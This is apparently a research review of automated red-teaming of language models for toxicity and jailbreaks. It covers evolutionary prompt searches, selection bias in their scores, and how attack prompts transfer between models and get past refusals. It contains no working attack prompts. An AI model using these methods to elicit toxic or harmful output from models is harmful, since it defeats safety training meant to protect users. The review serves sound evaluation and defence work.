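Single-response tests tend to underestimate failures on prompts that weren't selected for their scores, because one response per prompt can easily miss a rare failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that models that scored well on a shallow test all failed some of the time under repeated sampling. But if a search keeps a prompt because it produced a rare failure, that failure will look typical.

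### Whether a search can work with inflated scores

An inflated score can also affect the search while it is running. EvoTox uses all 50 of its tests on new rewrites, so a parent keeps its first score. If that score was too high by chance, rewrites that are actually more toxic may lose to the parent. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024) gives this risk as the reason for scoring the parent again in every generation, since a program may otherwise get stuck for a long time.

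Re-scoring can also do harm. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (Antipov and Doerr, 2024) analyses a simple program that changes a string of zeros and ones to lengthen the run of ones at its start. When the program never re-scored its parent string, it solved the problem about as fast as it would without noise, even when noise affected a fixed share of all evaluations. The version with re-scoring could handle only much rarer noise. Roughly, finding a better string whose true score matched the parent's inflated one was easier than dealing with new noise in every round.

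That argument assumes that rewriting a prompt changes its true score by more than the noise. In the worked example, the noise is twice as large as the differences between prompts, so the result may not apply to toxicity searches. The example still shows that a program can make real progress while storing wrong scores. Testers can leave the search as it is and correct the reported scores by sampling new responses to the final prompts.

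In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) sampled ten responses to every prompt. They call the average score the prompt's strength and the highest score its success. A prompt that scored well in the search because of one lucky response can have high success and low strength.

### What happens to the comparison with baselines

Selection bias casts less doubt on EvoTox's lead over its baselines than on its absolute scores. Corbo and colleagues gave every method the same number of tests, so the baselines benefited from luck too. If responses were equally noisy for all the methods, luck would raise their scores by about the same amount and have little effect on the gaps between them.

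Comparisons of success rates can be badly misleading when the methods get different numbers of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a published comparison of two jailbreak methods with success rates of 89 and 31 per cent. The method with the higher rate had 392 responses per request to choose from, and the other had one. A request that works only 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 attempts.

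They also tested the effect of repetition alone. They sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a high temperature, and got at least one success for 83 per cent of them. An earlier study had reported 31 per cent for the same model and requests, using one response per request. That study's best jailbreak reached 88 per cent with about 50 attempts, although the two studies used different judges. Much of the jailbreak's apparent success may have come from the number of attempts.

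Even with equal budgets, a method whose prompts draw more variable responses gains more from taking the maximum, although its average may be no higher. If two methods' prompts all have a true average score of 0.20, but the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 for one method and 0.08 for the other, the best of 50 scores will be about 0.25 for the first and 0.38 for the second. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this pattern when they raised the temperature. The success rate for single responses stayed near 20 per cent over most settings, while the rate for the best of 49 climbed.

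Random search sends ordinary questions that an aligned model nearly always answers politely, so its scores probably vary less than EvoTox's. Part of EvoTox's margin over random search could therefore reflect greater variability. That variability is useful to a tester who wants to find one toxic response, because the response is just as toxic even if it came from a lucky draw. The average matters more to someone building a library of reusable prompts, and scoring new responses to both methods' winning prompts would settle the comparison.

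### Two other causes of a fall

A score can also fall because the search fitted its prompts to one model. A phrase may draw toxic output from the source model because of a quirk in its training that other models may not share. The prompt's true average on the source model is then high, so its score will hold up when re-tested there and fall only on a target model.

Scores may also fall because the search fitted its prompts to the classifier's errors. Suppose the classifier gives high toxicity scores to polite replies that quote an insult to condemn it. A search will readily find prompts that draw such replies, and the scores will fall when a person rates them. Testing new responses from the same model won't reveal the problem, because the classifier will make the same mistake. If a target model also quotes the insult, the prompt will appear to transfer.

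*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme mathematical case in which a predictive model is accurate overall but wrong in one region. Optimisation selects an option in that region, where the model predicts a large benefit but the real benefit is zero. Using one part of the data to select the option and another to evaluate it does not help. Machine learning researchers call this kind of failure over-optimising a proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for the real goal.

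Only classifier errors that recur from one response to the next belong in this category. If the classifier misjudged one response because of how it happened to be worded, the error is part of the noise *E*, and fresh sampling removes it on average.

Each cause needs its own re-test:

| Cause of the fall | Re-test that isolates it | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky responses during the search | New responses from the source model | Prompts, model, settings, classifier |
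| Prompts fitted to the source model | Fresh scores on a target model, compared with fresh scores on the source model | Prompts, settings, classifier |
| Prompts fitted to the classifier's errors | Human ratings, or a separately built classifier, applied to the fresh responses | Prompts, model, responses |

The second classifier has to be independent of the first. In the comparison of jailbreak methods, one classifier selected the best response and another judged it. When Chouldechova and colleagues used the second classifier for both steps, success rates rose only modestly. But the two classifiers were trained on similar data, so they may have shared many errors.

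Classifier errors can also distort comparisons between models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both misbehave in half of their responses, and the classifier is right 80 per cent of the time on each. It misses more bad responses from the first system and wrongly flags more good ones from the second, so the measured rates are 46 and 60 per cent. A tester relying on those rates would wrongly conclude that the first system was safer.

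Without fresh scores on the source model, a replay mixes selection bias with the loss on the new model. Continuing the invented example, suppose a prompt with a search score of 0.34 averages 0.17 on a target model. Its fresh score on the source model is 0.228, so about two-thirds of the fall already occurs on the source model. The loss between the models is 25 per cent, rather than the 50 per cent calculated from the search score.

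The 30 to 54 per cent fall that Shelar and Desell reported for ToxSearch is a mixture of this kind, because it starts from search scores. They also kept the highest score when a prompt appeared more than once in their records, which adds a little more selection. The share due to luck is unknown, but one new response from the source model to each of the 437 prompts would be enough to estimate it on average. With noise as large as in the worked example, the standard error of the average score would be only about 0.004.

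## Experiments that try evolved prompts on other models

Among the teams described so far, only Shelar and Desell sent evolved toxicity prompts to models not used in the search. All six target models gave less toxic responses than the source model, but the experiment didn't include fresh scores on the source model or scores for ordinary prompts on the targets, which would help explain why. Other researchers have replayed related attacks with better controls, or on many more pairs of models, and their results help interpret the ToxSearch figures.

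### The ToxSearch replay

Shelar and Desell gathered the elite prompts from all ten of their searches on Llama 3.1 8B and removed duplicates, which left 437. They sent each prompt once to each target, with the same sampling settings as before, and scored the responses with Perspective's toxicity attribute. They also used pattern matching to count refusals and other invalid responses.

| Model | Mean score | Median | Standard deviation | Fall from source mean | Refusals |
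|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (source) | 0.342 | 0.333 | 0.050 | – | 5.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.240 | 0.259 | 0.104 | 30% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.208 | 0.206 | 0.098 | 39% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.193 | 0.218 | 0.117 | 44% | 25.6% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0.189 | 0.199 | 0.106 | 45% | 1.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.189 | 0.200 | 0.089 | 45% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.158 | 0.130 | 0.121 | 54% | 43.9% |

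The label "Llama 3.2 1B" appears twice in the published results, with means of 0.158 and 0.193. According to a later passage, the 3B model had the lowest mean, so the 0.158 almost certainly belongs to that model.

Toxicity fell by an average of 43 per cent across the six targets, and by more than half only on Llama 3.2 3B. Shelar and Desell slightly overstate the drop in their abstract, where they write that toxicity fell by roughly half on most targets.

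The target means are more reliable than the source mean in one respect, because nobody chose the prompts for their scores on the targets. Luck is therefore as likely to have lowered those scores as raised them. With 437 responses per model, the standard error of each mean is about 0.005. The gap of 0.004 between Llama 3.2 1B and the two models just below it is too small to distinguish from chance, but the gap between Qwen and Mistral looks real. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because one search often produces many near-copies of the same prompt, which are not independent tests.

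The highest single score on each target lay between 0.399 and 0.543. Shelar and Desell may be right that some prompts exploit weaknesses that several models share, but the high scores they cite are weak evidence for it. The largest of 437 draws from a normal distribution is typically about three standard deviations above the mean, which for these six models would be between 0.46 and 0.55. Scores this high would appear even if no prompt stood out from the rest. To find prompts that reliably work on several models, a tester would have to send the high-scoring prompts again.

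All seven models are small, with at most 9 billion parameters. The paper gives the compression level only for the copies of Llama 3.1 8B, so differences in compression may also have affected the comparison.

### How much of the fall happened between the models

The source mean of 0.342 appears to be an average of search scores, which selection bias tends to inflate. Shelar and Desell do not mention sending the prompts to the source model again, and the spread of the scores also suggests that they come from the search. The source model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.050 and none is below 0.279, as one would expect if the search had discarded everything lower. On every target model, the standard deviation is about twice as large and low scores are common. Scores for new responses from the source model would probably have varied more too.

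The size of the bias is unknown, but the loss between models is easy to work out for a range of possible fresh means.

| Assumed fresh mean on Llama 3.1 8B | Change on Qwen 2.5 7B | Average change on six targets | Change on Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.342 (no luck in the search scores) | −30% | −43% | −54% |
| 0.30 | −20% | −35% | −47% |
| 0.25 | −4% | −22% | −37% |
| 0.20 | +20% | −2% | −21% |

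The top and bottom rows lead to very different conclusions. If the fresh mean is close to 0.342, the prompts lose nearly half their toxicity on another model. If it is 0.20, they are about as toxic on the average target as on the source model, and Qwen's responses are more toxic than the source's. Neither extreme is especially likely, but the published data can't rule out either.

### The missing control prompts

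Even if the evolved prompts do average 0.240 on Qwen, measuring what the search contributed also requires Qwen's average score on unevolved prompts, and the 100 seed questions would be the natural choice. If the seed questions average 0.05, evolution has added 0.19. If they average 0.22, evolution has added almost nothing that carries over, and Qwen gives moderately high-scoring answers to questions on these subjects anyway.

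The second possibility is plausible because the seeds are questions about harmful activities, and a classifier may give a moderate score to an answer that discusses discrimination or abuse, even in neutral language. Shelar and Desell did not run the seeds on the target models.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, ran a toxicity replay that did include controls. They used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, rather than evolutionary search, and tested vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. The model under test receives a picture and the opening of a text, which it continues. The attacking program learns to edit the opening and produce pictures that make the continuation more toxic. Its source model was LLaVA, a small open model. A continuation counted as toxic if Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, scored it above 0.5 on at least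 one of six attributes.

Mao and colleagues measured the success rate on 1,000 openings held out of training, so the LLaVA figure has little of the selection bias that affects ToxSearch's source mean. As a control, they paired the original openings with pictures that the same image generator made before any adversarial training. They then sent the optimised text-picture pairs unchanged to other models. The table shows the percentage of continuations that were toxic, using the highest rate reported for the attack on each model.

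| Model | Ordinary pictures | Optimised text and pictures | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA (source) | 11.2% | 31.4% | 20.2 points | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 7.3% | 21.5% | 14.2 points | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6% | 16.0% | 10.3 points | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.8% | 13.6% | 8.8 points | 2.8 |

The success rate falls by 57 per cent between LLaVA and GPT-5.4, but so does the rate with ordinary pictures in the control column, so the fall alone is not evidence of partial transfer. GPT-5.4 produces fewer toxic continuations whatever the input, and the optimised inputs multiply its rate by about the same factor as they do LLaVA's. However, their advantage in percentage points shrinks by more than half. The ratio is more useful for judging whether the attack still works, while the difference matters more when counting toxic replies. The "gain retained" measure defined later in this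 report is based on the difference.

Transfer looks weaker when the STARE attack is compared with ART, an existing program in which language models repeatedly rewrite the request for a picture. ART's rate was 18.6 per cent on LLaVA, 13.3 per cent on Qwen and 12.8 per cent on Gemini. STARE's rate was 68 per cent higher than ART's on LLaVA, 62 per cent higher on Qwen and 25 per cent higher on Gemini. Part of what STARE learned on LLaVA may therefore be specific to LLaVA and models like it. Replaying a rival method's prompts can reveal this kind of overfitting, which a comparison with ordinary prompts alone would have missed.

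These results show that a fall of the size ToxSearch recorded can occur simply because the target models are less toxic in general. They don't supply the control that ToxSearch lacks, because continuing an already unpleasant text is a different task from answering a question, and ToxSearch doesn't use optimised pictures. Detoxify provided both the training reward and the scores in the table, so the attack may have learned to exploit some of Detoxify's errors.

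### Refusals and the Llama family

Shelar and Desell evolved prompts on a Llama model and tried them on other models. Llama 3.2 3B had the lowest mean of all the targets, and Llama 3.2 1B was in the middle, level with Phi and Gemma and below Qwen and Mistral. In the abstract, they correctly describe the small Llama models as the most resistant and Qwen and Mistral as keeping more of the toxicity. In the introduction and conclusion, though, they write that the prompts worked best on other Llama models, which their figures do not support.

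The two Llama 3.2 models differ from the other targets mainly in how often they refused. The 3B model refused 192 of the 437 prompts and the 1B model 112, while the other four targets together refused eight. A refusal is usually polite, so it should pull the average down. The effect can be estimated. If a model refuses a share *r* of the prompts, its mean score *M* is

*M* = *r* × *R* + (1 − *r*) × *A*

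where *R* is the average score of its refusals and *A* is the average score of its other responses. Shelar and Desell report *M* and *r* but not *R* or *A*. For an assumed *R*, the formula gives *A*.

The Llama 3.2 models may be at least as toxic as most of the others when they do answer, with their low overall means coming entirely from refusals. If refusals score 0.05 on average, the other responses average about 0.24 for both Llama 3.2 models, the same as for Qwen. If refusals score zero, the averages rise to 0.28 for the 3B model and 0.26 for the 1B model, which would be the highest among the targets. If refusals score 0.10, the averages are 0.20 for the 3B model and 0.23 for the 1B model, still above Phi and Gemma.

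Shelar and Desell suggest instead that these models refused more and gave less toxic answers when they did respond. They do not report separate averages that would support the second claim. Llama 3.2 3B has the lowest median of any target and also the widest spread, which is consistent with a mixture of low-scoring refusals and much higher-scoring answers.

This arithmetic calls for caution for two reasons. First, a model may refuse the most provocative prompts, so its remaining responses can't be compared directly with those of a model that answered every prompt. Second, refusals may score higher than expected. The program classed 25 of the source model's responses as refusals, although every prompt in the set had a search score of at least 0.279. If both figures refer to the same responses, Perspective gave moderate toxicity scores to 25 refusals, perhaps because they repeated offensive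 terms from the question. Pattern matching may also have counted responses as refusals when they began with an apology but then answered the question. Reading those 25 responses would quickly settle this.

### What jailbreak studies add about similar models

Replaying prompts from one source model on six targets covers six of the 42 source-target pairs that seven models can form. Angell and colleagues tested far more pairs, but with jailbreaks instead of toxicity prompts. They used 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters, which can form 380 pairs. The 20 models include all of ToxSearch's seven except Mistral and Phi.

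The team applied each of 33 existing jailbreak strategies to each of 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 inputs. Each model responded to each input ten times. A language model judge scored every response from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave with the original request. An input's strength is again the average of its ten scores, and its success is the highest.

For most inputs, all ten responses received the same score, but for nearly one in five, at least one response scored 0 and another scored 1, the two ends of the scale. Collecting only one response per prompt in a replay can still give an estimate of the average over many prompts, but it gives very little information about any particular prompt whose scores vary this much.

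Angell and colleagues then asked whether the similarity of two models predicts transfer between them. To measure similarity, they gave both models the same 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded each model's internal representation of every instruction, which is a long list of numbers that the model computes as it processes the text. For each instruction they found the 100 others with the closest representations. In one model, the nearest neighbours of a request for a soup recipe might be mostly other recipes, while in another they might be mostly other short requests. The similarity of two models is

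similarity = neighbour links found in both models ÷ neighbour links found in at least one

If two models shared 50 of their 100 neighbours for every instruction, the similarity would be 50 ÷ 150, or 0.33. The measure ignores distances, so it can compare models whose representations have different lengths or scales. Values above 0.5, which require sharing about two-thirds of the neighbours, were rare.

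To measure transfer, they labelled an input as successful on the target model if at least one of its ten responses there scored 0.5 or more. They calculated how often a successful input had a higher strength on the source model than an unsuccessful one. This measure, usually called the AUROC in this setting, is calculated in the same way as the effect size *Â* in the EvoTox experiments. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the source model predicts success on the target no better than chance, and 1 means that it separates successes from failures perfectly. For each pair of models, the team averaged the values for the two directions.

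Jailbreaks never transferred weakly between very similar models. They transferred strongly between some dissimilar models but not others, so low similarity does not guarantee safety. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, transfer rose more steadily with similarity. Training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests made the two more similar and improved jailbreak transfer between them, which suggests that similarity is a cause of transfer.

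### Compliance and toxicity are different outcomes

The judge in these experiments scores replies for harmful help, which Perspective does not measure. A reply that refuses the request and insults the user would get a low score from the judge and a high one from Perspective. The opposite pattern appeared in the EvoTox experiments, where AutoDAN's jailbreaks were rarely refused but produced much less toxic replies than EvoTox's prompts did.

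A model that politely refuses produces neither harmful help nor toxic text, so getting past a refusal matters for both. Once the model answers, harmful help depends on the information it has and will provide, while toxicity depends on its tone and wording. Findings about refusals are therefore more likely to apply to evolved toxicity prompts than findings about the content of the answers.

A difference in what the two experiments measure helps to reconcile the general result about similar models with the low scores of the Llama 3.2 models. Angell and colleagues measured whether the inputs that are strongest on one model are also the ones that succeed on another, whereas ToxSearch's averages measure how high the scores are. A target model could refuse three times as often as the source and still be most vulnerable to the same inputs, which would give it a low average score but a high AUROC.

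Angell and colleagues also used only harmless instructions to measure similarity, so that the measure would not depend on safety mechanisms that react to sensitive content. Two models can therefore score as similar even if one refuses far more of the evolved prompts.

The ranking question would be hard to answer from the ToxSearch data, even if the team published a score for each prompt. All 437 prompts had high search scores that differed little, and some of those differences were noise. This makes it hard to predict from the scores which prompts succeed elsewhere. Similarly, university entrance scores may be strongly related to later grades among all applicants, but barely so among those who scored in the top few per cent. A better test would replay a random sample of all the prompts the search tried, including those it rejected.

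### Why text prompts can work on several models

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why a prompt evolved against one model might affect another with different parameters. Models trained on similar data with similar goals learn to respond to the same input in similar ways, even if they compute the response differently. An attack that changes the input can therefore work on all of them, while an attack that changes a model's internal numbers usually works only on that model.

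They prove this in a simplified case. Let a network turn an input *x* into an internal representation φ(*x*) and then into an output with a set of weights *w*:

*f*(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*)

A second network uses a different internal representation, obtained by multiplying the first one by the inverse of a matrix *Q*, and has weights that compensate exactly:

φ₂(*x*) = *Q*⁻¹ φ(*x*) and *w*₂ = *Q*ᵀ *w*

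The factors *Q* and *Q*⁻¹ cancel, so *w*₂ · φ₂(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*) for every input. If an attacker changes the input from *x* to *x*′, both networks' outputs change by the same amount, and the attack transfers perfectly. If the attacker instead adds a small vector *d* to the internal representation, the first network's output changes by *w* · *d* and the second's by *w* · (*Q d*), which generally differ.

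Evolved prompts are ordinary text, so they belong to the kind of attack that can transfer. But real models do not compute identical functions, so the argument gives no reason to expect perfect transfer. It suggests that prompts will carry over where the models have learned the same reactions, for instance from the same insults and quarrels in their training text, and will fail where later training has made their reactions differ. Gupta and colleagues also saw some indication that text attacks transferred better between vision-language models built on the same family of language model. One might have expected the same pattern in ToxSearch.

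In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at refusals by studying short nonsensical strings that attackers append to harmful requests. Earlier researchers had found that much of a model's tendency to refuse corresponds to a single direction in its internal representations. This direction is the average representation of many harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. The further a prompt's representation lies along it, the more the model treats the prompt as something to refuse.

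In their analysis, an appended string was more likely to transfer if it pushed the model's representation of the request strongly away from refusal, and if the request without the string was not far along the refusal direction. Similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted transfer. Strings made on a Llama 3.2 model, which is harder to jailbreak, worked better on a Qwen model than strings made on Qwen worked on Llama.

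The ToxSearch results fit this account. The evolved prompts had already got past most of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals. Qwen 2.5 7B refused none of them, while the two Llama 3.2 models refused a great many. Whether a model refuses may therefore depend more on its own safety training than on its family, though family may still influence the tone of the answers it does give. This is a conjecture, because nonsensical strings and readable questions may work in different ways, and Ball and colleagues measured compliance. Shelar and Desell could test part of it without generating new responses, by scoring refusals and other responses separately for each target model.

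The lopsided pattern also suggests testing prompts evolved on Qwen against Llama models. If Qwen refuses as rarely during a search as it did in the replay, the search would not have to find prompts that avoid refusals. Those prompts might fail on Llama models far more often than Llama's prompts fail on Qwen, so an estimate of transfer between Llama and Qwen based on one direction would be misleading. The same caution applies to the classifier and the seed questions, since ToxSearch used only one classifier and one set of questions.

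### Old prompts on newer models

Developers who keep old prompts need to know how quickly the prompts lose their effect, but there is little evidence on this, and most of it concerns jailbreaks. In *Atoxia*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write requests that get small open models to give harmful answers, then tried the requests on three OpenAI models. They did the same with AdvPrompter, another team's program. The table gives the percentage of test items for which at least one of ten attempts succeeded, as judged by GPT-4o.

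| Attacking program and the model it trained on | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPrompter, Llama 2 7B | 82.7% | 10.6% | 14.4% |
| Atoxia, Llama 2 7B | 91.4% | 44.2% | 61.5% |
| Atoxia, Llama 3 8B | 84.6% | 45.2% | 54.8% |

All three attacks did worse on the two newer models than on GPT-3.5 Turbo. None of them had trained on an OpenAI model, so the fall can't be due to requests fitted to GPT-3.5. The newer models were probably harder to attack, but the size of the fall depended heavily on the attack. AdvPrompter and the version of Atoxia trained on Llama 2 had almost equal success rates on GPT-3.5 Turbo. On GPT-4o, AdvPrompter's rate was 83 per cent lower and Atoxia's was 33 per cent lower. A developer who had kept only AdvPrompter's requests would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved in GPT-4o.

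Old prompts lose effectiveness at different rates, so a library with several kinds of prompt gives a more reliable picture than one built by a single method. The model's age isn't the only factor, since GPT-4o mini resisted most of these attacks better than the larger GPT-4o. All three models are now old, and the results concern help with harmful requests, so the percentages are weak evidence about toxicity in the models of late 2026.

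OpenAI's replay of old jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra, with the bias described earlier, points the same way as these figures.

None of the studies described here tested one set of evolved toxicity prompts on successive versions of the same model. ToxSearch comes closest, with its move from Llama 3.1 8B to the Llama 3.2 models, but the newer models are also much smaller, so the comparison does not show the effect of an update at constant size. None of the studies replayed evolved toxicity prompts on a leading commercial model either. The most recent target in the toxicity replays is GPT-5.4, which Mao and colleagues tested with pictures, and OpenAI has since released several newer models.

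A developer who still has the old version could run the missing experiment in about two days on a single machine. Generating ten responses to each of the 437 prompts with both versions would produce 8,740 responses, and adding an equally large set of control prompts would bring the total to 17,480. This estimate assumes ten seconds per response, the typical time for EvoTox's source models.

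## Tests on new prompts and new topics

A replay sends the same prompts to a different model. Testers can also keep the model and change the prompts, which shows how far a finding extends beyond the exact text that the search produced. Three claims need separate tests:

- **An evolved prompt still works after rewording.** The soup prompt would still draw a rude review if someone changed a few words.
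- **The search works from new seeds.** It would find toxic responses if it started from a question about bus timetables instead of soup.
- **The weakness extends to new topics.** A model that writes rude soup reviews would also be rude about films and hotels.

### Rewording an evolved prompt

ToxSearch rewrote its own prompts thousands of times, and Shelar and Desell recorded how each of its twelve operators changed the score. They averaged the results over ten searches.

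| Operator | Unusable attempts | Attempts that reached the elite | Average change in score | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | 13% | 5.9% | −0.06 | Parent |
| Antonym replacement | 5% | 6.3% | −0.06 | Parent |
| Filling in a hidden word | 28% | 5.6% | −0.06 | Parent |
| Negation | 18% | 4.5% | −0.07 | Parent |
| Translation into Hindi and back | 20% | 4.4% | −0.08 | Parent |
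| Paraphrase | 40% | 3.0% | −0.07 | Parent |
| Change of style | 41% | 2.5% | −0.07 | Parent |
| Spelling mistakes | 54% | 3.0% | −0.07 | Parent |
| Adding a harmful concept | 39% | 4.1% | −0.06 | Parent |
| Informed rewriting, from EvoTox | 44% | 8.3% | −0.18 | Best of the top ten prompts |
| Fusing two prompts | 56% | 2.1% | −0.06 | Mean of two parents |
| Pairing similar sentences | 0% | 2.0% | −0.06 | Mean of two parents |

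An attempt was unusable if the prompt generator refused, ignored the instruction or returned something other than a question. Of the usable new prompts, only 4 to 15 per cent reached the elite, depending on the operator.

These figures suggest that high toxicity scores depend on a prompt's exact wording, and that changing even one word can lower them. Most of ToxSearch's rewrites didn't keep the original prompt's score.

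The average change probably understates how much scores fall when the program rewrites high-scoring parents, because many parents had low scores to begin with. In its default mode, the program rewrites one elite and one non-elite parent. If the non-elite scores did not change, the elite scores would have to fall by 0.12 on average for the overall change to be −0.06.

The examples that Shelar and Desell published with their June 2026 comparison fit this picture. Where a single parent scored below 0.05, its rewrite did too. In five examples with a parent above 0.2, the new prompt scored between 0.01 and 0.12. In one of those five, two prompts that differed by a single word scored almost the same (0.4789 and 0.4790), but the prompt the program made by joining them scored 0.0131. These examples are illustrations and may not be typical.

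Selection bias could account for part of these falls. With the invented figures from the earlier worked example, a prompt that scored 0.34 in the search would have only about a 28 per cent chance of reaching 0.28 if a tester re-sent it unchanged.

In the table, replacing a word with its opposite lowered the score by 0.06, the same amount as replacing it with a synonym. This fits the explanation, because if luck had raised the parents' scores, any rewrite of them would lose about the same amount. If the prompt's meaning were causing the toxicity, the opposite word should have lowered the score more. But the drops could also be equal if the model reacts to exact wording more than to meaning.

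The operators are also hard to rank because their changes are measured against different scores. Informed rewriting has by far the largest average fall, mainly because it is compared with the highest score, yet it reached the elite more often than any other operator. The standard deviation of its changes was 0.11, slightly below that of the nine operators compared with a single parent, although Shelar and Desell call it a high-variance operator that may worsen overfitting.

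The two operators that combine prompts have an easier baseline, because each new prompt is compared with the mean of its parents' scores. If the parents scored 0.34 and 0.02, the mean is 0.18, so a new prompt that scores 0.12 counts as a fall of 0.06, although it is 0.22 below the better parent. The elite rates do not have this problem, but they are noisy. Only one of the 66 pairs of operators differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

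### Starting from other questions

EvoTox draws a new seed for each search, so its 100 repeats per setting covered many different questions and its success did not depend on a handful of them. The ToxSearch repeats all started from the same 100 questions, and the June comparison again used a fixed set, so neither can show this. Shelar and Desell drew their questions from a pool large enough for 24 non-overlapping sets of 100, so they could easily repeat the searches with other seeds.

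Both programs start only from questions about harmful subjects, not from ordinary requests, such as help with a cover letter, or from angry complaints. ToxSearch also discards any rewrite that isn't a question. Success when starting from a new HarmfulQA question is therefore weak evidence that the search would work from the kinds of prompts most people write.

Two papers suggest that the starting material matters. *RedRFT* (2025), a benchmark for attack programs trained by reinforcement learning, lists evolutionary search among the methods whose success depends heavily on good handcrafted starting prompts. It makes this point to support a rival approach, but there is also experimental evidence. In *Compositional Evolutionary Probing of LLM Safety Alignment* (ICML 2026), an evolutionary program assembled inputs for Llama 3 8B from a pool of text fragments, and the pool's contents affected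 the findings more than its size did. Those inputs were not readable questions, so the effect may be larger or smaller for EvoTox and ToxSearch.

Some programs write prompts without relying closely on a seed list. *AutoRed* (2025) describes one such program. Its developers used it to build two test sets, of 820 and 6,342 prompts, and tried them on eight models that had played no part in generating them. The success rates were high on all eight, while prompts from competing methods worked well on some models and poorly on others. The result concerns attack success and comes from the program's own developers, but it suggests that such prompts can still carry over to new models.

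### Topics that recur across models

Several models may share a weakness even if no single prompt exposes it in all of them. EvoTox provides some evidence on this. Corbo and colleagues counted how often each of its five categories of rewrite came up when rewrites competed to become the next parent. If the category made no difference, each would have a 20 per cent share.

Racist and homophobic rewrites had the two largest shares on all four models. Racist rewrites ranked first on Llama 3 and Mistral, reaching about 32 per cent, and homophobic rewrites ranked first on Vicuna and DeepSeekV3, reaching about 30 per cent. Sexist rewrites ranked third on every model, with at most 20 per cent, and generally toxic rewrites reached at most 15 per cent.

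This pattern looks more stable than the effect of individual prompts, which lost much of their toxicity when Shelar and Desell replayed them on other models. It is also plausible, because models trained on similar text may learn the same prejudices but respond differently to a particular sentence. If the pattern holds, a developer could use old results to decide which topics to search first in a new model, even if the old prompts no longer worked.

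The agreement between models could have other causes. All the searches used the same seeds and the same classifier, and two versions of Vicuna wrote prompts for every model. If Vicuna is better at writing provocative racist rewrites than insulting ones, the racist category will score high on every model. Perspective may contribute too, since its "identity attack" attribute could give a higher score to any reply about prejudice.

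The shares also don't measure how toxic the responses were. If the best racist rewrite always scored 0.31 and the best sexist one always scored 0.30, the racist category would come first every time, although the difference would hardly matter to a reader. Average scores for each category would be more informative, especially if a second classifier gave the same ranking.

None of this strictly tests a new topic, because the search included all five categories. A tester could leave a sixth category, such as ridicule of disabled people, out of the search and then check whether prompts found in the other five predict how the model behaves in that one.

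### Searches designed for variety

Rainbow Teaming, a program from 2024, was designed to find varied attacks. It keeps an archive with separate places for predefined styles and topics of attack, so attacks of one kind cannot displace all the others. RainbowPlus, included in the earlier comparison of peak scores, works similarly. Shelar and Desell object that people have to choose the categories in advance, and that such an archive may miss attacks that fit none of them.

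Their alternative, ToxSearch-S, forms groups during the search. It calls these groups species, and the highest-scoring prompt in each is the leader. For every new prompt, the program calculates the distance to the existing leaders:

distance = 0.7 × difference in meaning + 0.3 × difference in response scores

The difference in response scores covers eight Perspective attributes, so two prompts with similar wording can end up in different species if one elicits threats and the other profanity. A prompt joins the nearest species if its distance to that species' leader is below 0.25. Otherwise it goes into a reserve, where new species can form. Each species holds at most 25 prompts. If the program breeds from a species for seven generations without improving its best score, it stops using that species.

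In the first experiments, Shelar compared five searches with species and five without, all on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Measure | ToxSearch | ToxSearch-S |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Median of the ten highest scores | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| 95th percentile of all scores | 0.31 | 0.30 |

At one point the paper gives a maximum of 1.0 for ToxSearch-S, which conflicts with the 0.73 it reports everywhere else.

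In both versions, about 95 per cent of the prompts scored roughly 0.3 or lower. ToxSearch-S did better only in the top few per cent, where luck has the most influence. The ten highest scores could also come from a few closely related prompts. Shelar ran both versions for 50 generations, which does not guarantee the same number of prompts.

The species version also covered more topics. One of the measures was the effective number of topics, which takes into account how evenly the prompts are distributed:

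effective number of topics = exp(−sum of *share* × ln *share* over all topics)

Ten equally common topics give a value of 10. If one topic accounts for 91 per cent of the prompts and nine others for 1 per cent each, the value is about 1.6. A search therefore scores low for variety if nearly all its prompts are on one topic, even if the rest cover many others.

The June comparison was less favourable to ToxSearch-S, which showed no significant advantage in peak scores and had the lowest median peak of the three programs. Shelar and Desell also used two measures of variety among the 50 most toxic prompts from each search, and these gave conflicting results.

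The first measure was spread, the average difference in meaning between two prompts. Every RainbowPlus search had a larger spread than every search by the other two programs. The second measure was the number of clusters, or groups of at least three closely related prompts. ToxSearch-S had significantly more clusters than RainbowPlus. ToxSearch-S and the plain version did not differ significantly on either measure, so the benefit of adding species remains uncertain.

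A high cluster count isn't necessarily better. Fifty prompts on fifty unrelated subjects would have a large spread but no clusters, while fifty prompts in ten tight groups would have ten clusters. A tester who wants to cover as many topics as possible would prefer the first collection. The second would be more useful for checking whether a weakness survives changes in wording, because it contains several versions of each idea.

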